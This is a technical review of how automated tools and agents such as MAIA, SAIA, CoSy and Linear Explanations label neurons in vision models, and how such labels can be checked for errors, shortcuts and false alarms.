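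Even with the best tools, people found the right answer less than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No tool revealed the style triggers. Heatmap methods had an easier task, because they received images that already contained a trigger, but most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

Although these tools produce pictures rather than neuron labels, two of the results matter for labeling. People were better than CLIP at matching the pictures to the triggers, which is more evidence that a CLIP labeler can miss what a person would see. Pictures of what activates ten hidden neurons were less useful than pictures of what activates the target class's output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognize a trigger through several neurons together and many of the individual neurons respond to irrelevant features.

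The choice of neurons may also have contributed. The researchers doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary validation images and kept the ten neurons that raised the target class's score most. A neuron that responds only to a smiley patch has an activation near zero on those images, so doubling it barely changes the score. Limited probe images could therefore have led the researchers to exclude the most important neurons before anyone looked at them.

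### MAIA, an agent that experiments on neurons

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) tested neuron labels directly. Their agent, MAIA, is a vision-language model (GPT-4V) that writes and runs small programs to investigate a neuron. It usually starts with the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most. It then proposes an explanation and generates or edits pictures to test it, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt to see whether the activation falls. It revises the explanation based on the results.

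An agent that generates its own images can separate features that happen to appear together in the probe dataset. In the waterbird example, MAIA could generate the missing images of waterbirds on land, but only if it tried that combination.

To test MAIA against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector that takes text instructions. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. A third group responded to one concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true description and two candidate labels, and chose the closer one:

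| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |

The experts used the same tools as MAIA and labeled only a quarter of the neurons. Their labels and MAIA's seem about equally good, but these percentages don't measure how often either was correct. If a neuron responds to trains or instruments, and MILAN labels it "animals" while MAIA labels it "trains", MAIA's label wins the comparison even though it leaves out instruments.

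MAIA's advantage over MILAN on real neurons depended on the layer. The researchers used each neuron's label to generate pictures that should activate it. In the last block of a ResNet-152, pictures based on MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 5.41 for MILAN's. In the four earlier groups of layers, the two were almost equal.

### Can MAIA find neurons that rely on the background?

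In another experiment, which is closer to a real audit, Rott Shaham and colleagues used Spawrious, a set of artificial images of four dog breeds. Each breed appears mostly against one kind of background in the training images, so a ResNet-18 trained on them learns to use the background as a shortcut. The pairings change in the test images.

The researchers selected the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer, and MAIA ran experiments on each to judge whether it recognized a breed regardless of background. It kept 22. They then trained a simple classifier on those neurons, using only images with the original pairings:

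| Neurons used | Number | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| All, in the original model | 512 | 73.1% |
| Most informative | 50 | 77.9% |
| Most informative | 22 | 75.7% |
| Random | 22 | 70.5% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Chosen using balanced images | 22 | 86.5% |

The classifier using MAIA's 22 neurons was much more accurate than those using other sets of 22 chosen without balanced images, so MAIA's judgments contained useful information about the shortcut. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that experiments on individual neurons can help repair a model. But it is one demonstration on one network, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of the 28 rejected neurons really relied on the background, because MAIA could have rejected several good breed detectors and still produced a better classifier.

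MAIA also looked for biases in a ResNet-152's output neurons. For "flagpole", it found that the network behaved uniformly. Neuhaus and colleagues, however, found that another network misclassified seven of ten pictures of US flags as flagpoles. The two studies used different networks and also looked for different things. MAIA was told to find class-related pictures that got a low score, or a preference for some kinds of flagpole over others. Neither instruction called for testing pictures with a flag but no pole.

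### How MAIA fails

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA is prone to confirmation bias and sometimes draws conclusions from too few images. To reduce the bias, they let MAIA get image descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V that isn't given the current hypothesis. They still consider human supervision necessary, and warn that a shortcut may exist even if MAIA doesn't find it.

The image tools also cause errors because they don't always follow instructions, particularly instructions to remove something. If the editing tool fails to remove a hospital marking from an X-ray, the neuron's activation stays the same, and MAIA could wrongly conclude that the marking doesn't affect the neuron. The researchers therefore told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals. Using a better image generator, DALL-E 3, improved the labels.

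Running MAIA on a whole network is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports costs of about $65 to label 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and $116 to label 100 in a vision transformer, using GPT-4o. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the vision transformer neurons. Some other vision-language models worked poorly in place of GPT-4o because they wrote code that didn't run or lost track of the images.

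*AnyBottle* (2026) used MAIA with smaller models that run locally. Its instructions recommend one to three generated or edited pictures per experiment and tell the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. This keeps the procedure manageable, but with so few pictures at a time, the agent may still draw hasty conclusions.

### An agent that checks its own diagnosis

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, extended MAIA's approach with a step that tests the agent's conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, studies the model's output for a class instead of a hidden neuron:

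1. SAIA experiments on the model and proposes a feature that it relies on, such as an educational setting for "teddy bear".
2. A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures of teddy bears in such settings and ten for pictures of teddy bears elsewhere.
3. An image generator makes the pictures, and the model under study scores them.
4. If the two groups' scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA looks for the reason and starts another round. In the teddy bear example, it noticed that the highest scores went to pictures of children interacting with the bear.

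SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds, with a maximum of ten.

Li and colleagues tested it on 130 artificial models with 18 types of built-in dependence. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for the feature it depends on. A bird model that depends on beaches, for example, gives a bird its full score if the second detector finds a beach, and a reduced score if it doesn't.

SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of three alternatives: a MAIA-style agent, the best of ten MAIA-style runs, and a method that only describes the top-scoring images. This test probably favors SAIA because it resembles the one SAIA uses to revise its answers. GPT-4 also compared the descriptions with the true dependence. When the dependence was strong, it chose SAIA's in only 59% to 62% of comparisons with the alternatives. Checking the conclusion seems to help, but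 the descriptions themselves improve only modestly.

Ten further models depended on two features. In five, both had to be present for a full score, such as a wooden bench on a beach. In the other five, either was enough:

| Features needed | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
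| Either | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Both agents missed both features in three of the five "either" models, which resemble polysemantic neurons. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents stop searching once they have found one feature, which could explain why they miss the second but not why they miss both. For the bench model that responded to wood or beaches, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. An auditor relying on that description would have investigated backrests, which had no effect.

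### What the agents expect to see

SAIA's tests also provide some of the clearest evidence of labeler bias. The benchmark includes models with familiar associations, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by men, and models with those associations reversed, such as one that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. Both kinds use the same objects and features, so an unbiased agent should do about equally well on them.

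SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for the reversed models, though they improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations probably lead to confirmation bias. This matters for audits because, without a tool, people are least likely to notice the shortcuts they don't expect.

The image generator may also contribute. It almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used the tie detector that responds more strongly to ties on men and varied the share of men in the generated pictures. SAIA found the right answer at every ratio but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, because having few pictures of women for comparison gave it less evidence that gender mattered.

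SAIA can recover from some failures of this kind. When Li and colleagues returned blank pictures for half of its requests, it detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. It could then ignore the blank pictures or edit real photographs instead.

Li and colleagues also used SAIA on two real models, whose shortcuts aren't all known. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers. On generated pictures, CLIP's average score was 0.22 with a classroom and 0.17 without one, but on real photographs the scores were closer, at 0.25 and 0.23. SAIA also reported that crosswalks help the object detector YOLOv8 detect pedestrians. Here the gap was larger on real photographs, with average scores of 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. Photographs without crosswalks may differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrians are, so this gap doesn't prove that the crosswalk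 is the cause.

### How often do the tools accuse a sound model?

Of these studies, only Adebayo and colleagues' ran the tools on models confirmed to be sound and measured the false alarms:

| Study | What the tool explained | Known answer | Sound models for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Predictions and classes | Tag, stripes or blur | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | Mainly classes | 12 triggers | No |
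| Rott Shaham and colleagues | Neurons | 85 artificial neurons, and backgrounds in Spawrious | No |
| Li and colleagues | Classes | 130 built-in dependences | No |

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test neuron labels, so their study can't provide a false-alarm rate for them. Koller and colleagues' study provides one example of a false alarm. Their method still flagged color as a problem in the network for gray digits, after they had removed the color.

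False alarms matter because most classes in an audit may be sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes depend on a shortcut and a tool flags 80% of them. If it also flags 1% of the sound classes, the auditor gets 40 correct diagnoses and about 10 false ones. If it flags 10% of the sound classes, it still finds 80% of the shortcuts, but the auditor gets 95 false diagnoses, and about seven in ten diagnoses are wrong.

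SAIA could name a bias even in a sound model, because it is instructed to reveal biases and returns the best explanation it found if none passes its test after ten rounds. A weak score on that test would be a warning, but only if the auditor saw it along with the description.

### What planted defects leave untested

Researchers who plant a defect usually choose something with a name. Casper and colleagues selected objects that most people would recognize and included the right answer among the eight options. Rott Shaham and colleagues used only concepts that their object detector could find. In most of Li and colleagues' models, a short text prompt defines the planted feature. These choices make the vocabulary problem much easier than it would be for a neuron that responds to a texture or an arrangement of edges.

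Defects seem harder to find when they change how a picture looks without adding an object that a person could point to. Background blur was the hardest signal to detect in Adebayo and colleagues' study, and none of the tools that Casper and colleagues tried revealed the style triggers.

The designer also needs images of the defect to plant it, so such images exist. The tools don't always receive them, but an image generator can draw a beach, a fork or a woman wearing a tie much more easily than a hospital marking.

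Planted defects also tend to be strong, and Casper and colleagues warn that real defects may be harder to find as a result. Adding the signal changed more than 85% of the relevant predictions in Adebayo and colleagues' shortcut models, and most of Casper and colleagues' patch and style triggers worked more than 90% of the time. Their object triggers, such as the fork, worked only 31% to 43% of the time, which may be more realistic.

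Even the known answer can depend on a labeler. In Li and colleagues' bird model, SigLIP decides whether a picture shows a beach. If SigLIP also labels deserts as beaches, the bird model depends on sand, and an agent that correctly reports this would seem wrong. To allow for such errors, Li and colleagues also scored the true descriptions and used the result as an upper limit for any description's score.

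## How can a wrong label be caught before anyone acts on it?

If a label is correct, new images of the named concept should activate the neuron, and most other images shouldn't. An auditor can test this before deleting a neuron or reporting a shortcut.

### Generating images from the label

Collecting photographs for every label is slow, especially when the label is something like "long, thin objects". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use an image generator instead:

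1. Give the label to Stable Diffusion XL and make 50 pictures of the concept.
2. Show the network these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the collection it was trained on.
3. Compare the neuron's activations on the two groups.

They use two scores for the comparison. One is AUC, with the generated pictures as the examples of the concept. The other, the Mean Activation Difference (MAD), measures the size of the gap:

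$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{generated}} - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation on a group, and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation on the control photographs.

Kopf and colleagues validated the scores on 50 output neurons in each of four networks. In ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 for the true class names and 0.47 for randomly chosen ones. The average MAD was 6.46 for true names and −0.11 for random ones. The other networks gave similar results.

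MAD is safer than AUC for checking a single neuron's label. The AUCs of the random names had a standard deviation of 0.21, so if their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, about one random name in six would score above 0.68. The average AUC for true names was about 2.4 of these standard deviations above the average for random names, while the equivalent gap for MAD was more than eight standard deviations.

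For hidden neurons, no correct label is known. Kopf and colleagues compared three labeling methods on 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC:

| Network | Trained on | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
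| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's labels often scored close to chance, and FALCON's did too in a separate test on several layers of ResNet18. That test included neurons that FALCON would normally reject as unexplainable, but FALCON also did worse than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the 27 neurons it accepted.

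A correct label can get a low score if an image generator can't easily draw what it describes. MILAN produced labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns". Scores also fell in earlier layers, where neurons respond to simple patterns. Kopf and colleagues found that the methods often labeled these neurons as more complex things, so wrong labels probably contributed to the low scores there.

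Which method ranks highest also depends on the score used. INVERT had the highest AUC on four of the six networks, but CLIP-Dissect had the highest MAD on five. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which may give it an advantage when the labels are also scored by AUC.

The check takes a lot of computing time. Three graphics processors took about 12 minutes to make the pictures for three labels. At that rate, checking one label for each of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet50's last hidden layer would take almost six days.

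### A benchmark that resembles the method

Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy in 2026 to test LINE, in which a language model proposes labels and an image generator draws them. They averaged the results over 100 neurons per network. The table also gives the correlation between the neurons' activations and SigLIP's scores on real photographs:

| Method | AUC, ResNet50 (ImageNet) | AUC, ViT-B/16 | AUC, all six networks | Correlation, all six networks |
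|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.041 |

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did worse here than in the 2024 results. One likely reason is that Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the class names that Kopf and colleagues had added to the two methods' vocabularies.

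LINE's high AUC may overstate how accurate its labels are. LINE keeps the label whose generated pictures activate the neuron most, and CoSy then scores that label on pictures from the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL. If the generator tends to add something to its pictures of a concept, and the neuron responds to the addition, the label will do well in both steps even if the neuron doesn't respond to the concept itself.

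Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by switching LINE's image generator to FLUX. LINE's CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, so the shared generator explains only part of its lead. But LINE still chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron.

LINE also came first on the correlation test, which uses no generated pictures. But Describe-and-Dissect, which had the lowest AUC, was a close second and beat LINE on both networks trained on Places365. A software bug also lowered Describe-and-Dissect's results on the two vision transformers. LINE's labels seem good, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which test is used.

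### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs and has the label "dalmatian". Generated pictures of dalmatians will activate it strongly, so the label will have a high AUC on CoSy. CoSy cannot show that the label is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in 18 measures that researchers use, or could use, to score neuron labels. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of a concept's correct labels, as they did when comparing IoU with AUC. This imitates a neuron label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added false labels until the concept had twice as many, which imitates a neuron label that is too broad.

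A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows some of the results for real neurons:

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
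| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Recall is the share of the neuron's active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. The F1-score, which combines the two, also passed, as did cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

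People effectively measure recall when they look at a neuron's top-activating images and judge whether the label fits. For a neuron that responds only to dogs and cats, "animal" has perfect recall because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Pictures of bears and flamingos would show that the label is too broad, but they don't activate the neuron, so the checkers never see them.

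Recall can show that a label is too narrow, but only if the top images include what the label leaves out. "Dog" fits two of the three active images, so its recall is 0.67. But "lung opacity" has perfect recall for the X-ray neuron, which also responds more weakly to a hospital marking, because the marking doesn't appear in the top images.

Adding some random images isn't enough to solve the problem. When Oikarinen and colleagues used a sample of half top images and half random ones, the correlation fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra labels test. Correcting for the oversampling of top images would avoid this.

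CoSy's scores, AUC and MAD, fail the missing labels test because they change little when a neuron responds to some of the control photographs. Some of these photographs may show the concept without being marked, so penalizing the neuron for responding to them would penalize correct labels. But this insensitivity also means the scores largely don't reflect what a narrow label leaves out.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, then combining them:

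$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If every generated dalmatian activates the dog neuron, the precision is 1. If dalmatians make up 5% of the real images that activate it, the recall is 0.05, so the F1-score is only about 0.10.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared how well the measures ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, CoSy's AUC 0.76, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67. Most of the neurons tested were output neurons or others with a known concept, so the order could differ for hidden neurons.

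### Asking people about more than the top images

Calculating a correlation requires judging every image, which is expensive when people do the judging. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to estimate it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images at a time and selected those that contained a named concept, such as "ground beetle". The researchers then compared the workers' answers with the neuron's activations.

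One person's judgment of one image cost $0.004. Having three people judge all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600 per label, and the study covered 1,000 labels (five methods applied to 200 neurons).

A small random sample wouldn't work for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none. The researchers instead chose images with probability

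$$q(x) \propto \left|\tilde{a}(x)\,\tilde{c}_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + \epsilon\right|$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the neuron's activation and $\tilde{c}_{\text{SigLIP}}$ is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives other images a chance. The formula favors images that activate the neuron strongly and that SigLIP thinks show the concept. To correct for this, the researchers gave less weight to images that were more likely to be selected. They needed about 30 times fewer images than with random sampling for the same accuracy.

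The second problem was that workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If ten images in 1,000 show the concept, a worker with this error rate will mark about nine of them, along with about 129 of the other 990. The researchers therefore combined the answers with a prior probability $\pi$ that the concept is present. If two people both report it, the updated probability is

$$P = \frac{0.87^2\,\pi}{0.87^2\,\pi + 0.13^2\,(1-\pi)}$$

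The prior was either fixed at 0.01 or taken from SigLIP's estimate for each image. The SigLIP prior reduced the number of judgments needed by a further factor of five.

With two people judging 90 images, each label cost $0.72, or $720 for all 1,000. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without the two savings, about 150 times as much.

The table shows the average correlations:

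| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

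Linear Explanations, a 2024 method by Oikarinen and Weng, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but in this study it could use only one concept per neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best of the five methods because it alone fits the neuron's whole range of activations. They suggest that methods based on language models, such as MAIA, did worse because they focus on the images that activate the neuron most and because the labels they produce vary more in quality.

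Even the best labels left most of the neurons' behavior unexplained, since a correlation of 0.195 means the concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation. Longer descriptions can help. In an automatic test on ResNet-50, with SigLIP as the judge, a version of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts.

### When the check repeats the labeler's mistake

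A check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the labeler. Suppose CLIP has labeled a duck neuron "lake", as in the earlier example. If SigLIP also associates ducks with lakes, it will give high "lake" scores to the duck pictures that activate the neuron, and the wrong label will pass the correlation test.

Suppose 100 labels are wrong and a check normally catches 80% of wrong labels. It should miss 20. But if 50 of the wrong labels come from a confusion that also affects the check, it will miss those 50 and about ten of the others.

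The crowdsourced study used a SigLIP-based test to choose which methods to include. SigLIP also influenced which images people saw, provided one of the two priors, and supplied the verdicts used by the winning version of Linear Explanations.

SigLIP's prior can outweigh people's reports. The researchers limited it to between 0.001 and 0.999. If SigLIP can't recognize a hospital marking and its estimate is at the minimum, two people reporting the marking raise the probability to only 4%, and four would have to agree before it rose above one half. With the fixed prior, two reports would raise it to 31%.

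The researchers tested the prior on five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", which SigLIP probably recognizes well. The savings may not carry over to markings that SigLIP doesn't recognize.

The results with the fixed prior are therefore better evidence. Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead over the runner-up fell from 0.029 to 0.021 on ResNet-50 and from 0.052 to 0.028 on ViT-B/16. The individual averages had standard errors between 0.011 and 0.018, so these leads are fairly uncertain. On ResNet-50, the runner-up also changed from CLIP-Dissect to Describe-and-Dissect.

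People never rated the version of Linear Explanations that uses the dataset's class labels instead of SigLIP, so we can't tell from the study how much of the winning method's success came from SigLIP. The class-label version did better than MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect on both networks in the SigLIP-based test.

Image generators can share a labeler's associations. Because Li and colleagues' generator nearly always put ties on men, a neuron that responds to men could pass a test of the label "person wearing a tie". An auditor would have to ask the generator for a woman wearing a tie to discover the mistake.

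### Editing the feature out

Another way to test a label is to remove the named feature from an image and leave the rest unchanged. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to do this with photographs of places, then measured how neurons in a ResNet50 responded. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the neurons with those labels to nearly zero. Removing a barometer reduced the activation of a third neuron.

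These examples were selected, and Zaigrajew and colleagues also report failures in which the editing model left the feature in place or introduced visible flaws. A flaw can lower the activation, so someone has to look at the edited pictures. A control edit of similar size elsewhere in the picture also helps, as in DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

Even a perfect edit can support a label that is slightly wrong. Removing a volcano from an image also removes a cone-shaped mountain, so a neuron that responds to any such mountain would pass a test of the label "volcano". Replacing the volcano with an ordinary mountain of the same shape would be a better test. Edits can also miss a second trigger. Suppose a neuron responds to both lung opacity and a hospital marking. If the auditor removes the opacity from X-rays that have no marking, the neuron's activation will fall and the label "lung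 opacity" will look complete.

### Collecting counterexamples

Counterexamples can reveal problems with a label. If an image shows the named concept but doesn't activate the neuron, the label may be too broad or wrong. If an image activates the neuron without showing the concept, the label may be too narrow. Images with moderate activations are worth checking for triggers that the label leaves out.

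The probe dataset may already contain enough counterexamples. In the earlier waterbird example, the labeler missed some of the birds, so "water" narrowly beat "waterbird" as the label for a waterbird detector. An auditor who compares the two best labels needs to check only the images on which their verdicts differ:

| Labeler's verdict | Images | What a person would find |
|---|---|---|
| Water but no waterbird | 96 | 71 have a waterbird that the labeler missed |
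| Waterbird but no water | 21 | the verdicts are correct |

After these corrections, the IoU for "waterbird" rises from 0.85 to 0.99, while "water" stays at 0.90. The auditor finds the right label by looking at 117 images instead of 1,000. This works only if the right label is among the top candidates and the auditor notices the birds the labeler missed.

If the probe dataset has too few exceptions, such as pictures of water without a waterbird, the auditor has to find or generate more, but may not need many. If the neuron stays inactive on 60 randomly chosen pictures of this kind, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such pictures activate it. Pictures from one generator or one lake would be weaker evidence, because they may all lack something that activates the neuron.

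### Silencing the neuron

None of these checks shows whether the neuron affects the model's prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish between explaining which inputs activate a neuron and explaining how its activation changes the output, and their tests cover only the first.

To test whether an image feature affects a prediction through a particular neuron, an auditor can keep the image the same and change the neuron's activation. Suppose a pneumonia model gives a score of 0.80 to an X-ray with a hospital marking, and editing out the marking lowers the score to 0.55. The auditor then restores the marking but sets the neuron to the activation it had on the edited image. If the score falls to 0.60, the neuron accounts for most of the marking's effect. If it falls only to 0.79, the marking affects the prediction mainly through other neurons.

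A small change doesn't prove that the neuron is irrelevant. If two neurons detect the marking and either one is enough to affect the next layer, silencing one will change nothing.

Silencing a neuron can change the model's output a lot even when the neuron's label is wrong. If a neuron that detects waterbirds is mislabeled "water," silencing it will still lower the model's "waterbird" score. A developer could take this as proof that the model relies on water, when it has only lost one of its bird detectors. The label therefore needs to be tested separately before the result of silencing the neuron can support a diagnosis.

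### Choosing a check

The best check depends on what might have gone wrong:

| Possible failure | Check that can reveal it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The right concept isn't in the vocabulary | Generate pictures from the label and compare the neuron's response with control images | A related label that also activates the neuron, such as "crosswalk" for stripes |
| The probe dataset lacks important images | Label the neuron again with a different set of images, since resampling the old set can't add new ones | Triggers that are missing from both sets |
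| Two features nearly always appear together | Collect images that show each feature alone, or edit one feature out | Features that nobody thought to separate, and unintended changes in the edited images |
| The labeler confuses or overlooks concepts | Have people judge images across the neuron's whole range of activations, without a prior from a similar model | Mistakes that people also make, and features that only a specialist would recognize |
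| The neuron has little effect on the prediction | Change the neuron's activation on images that the model gets wrong | Effects shared by several neurons, and a wrong label on a neuron that does affect the prediction |
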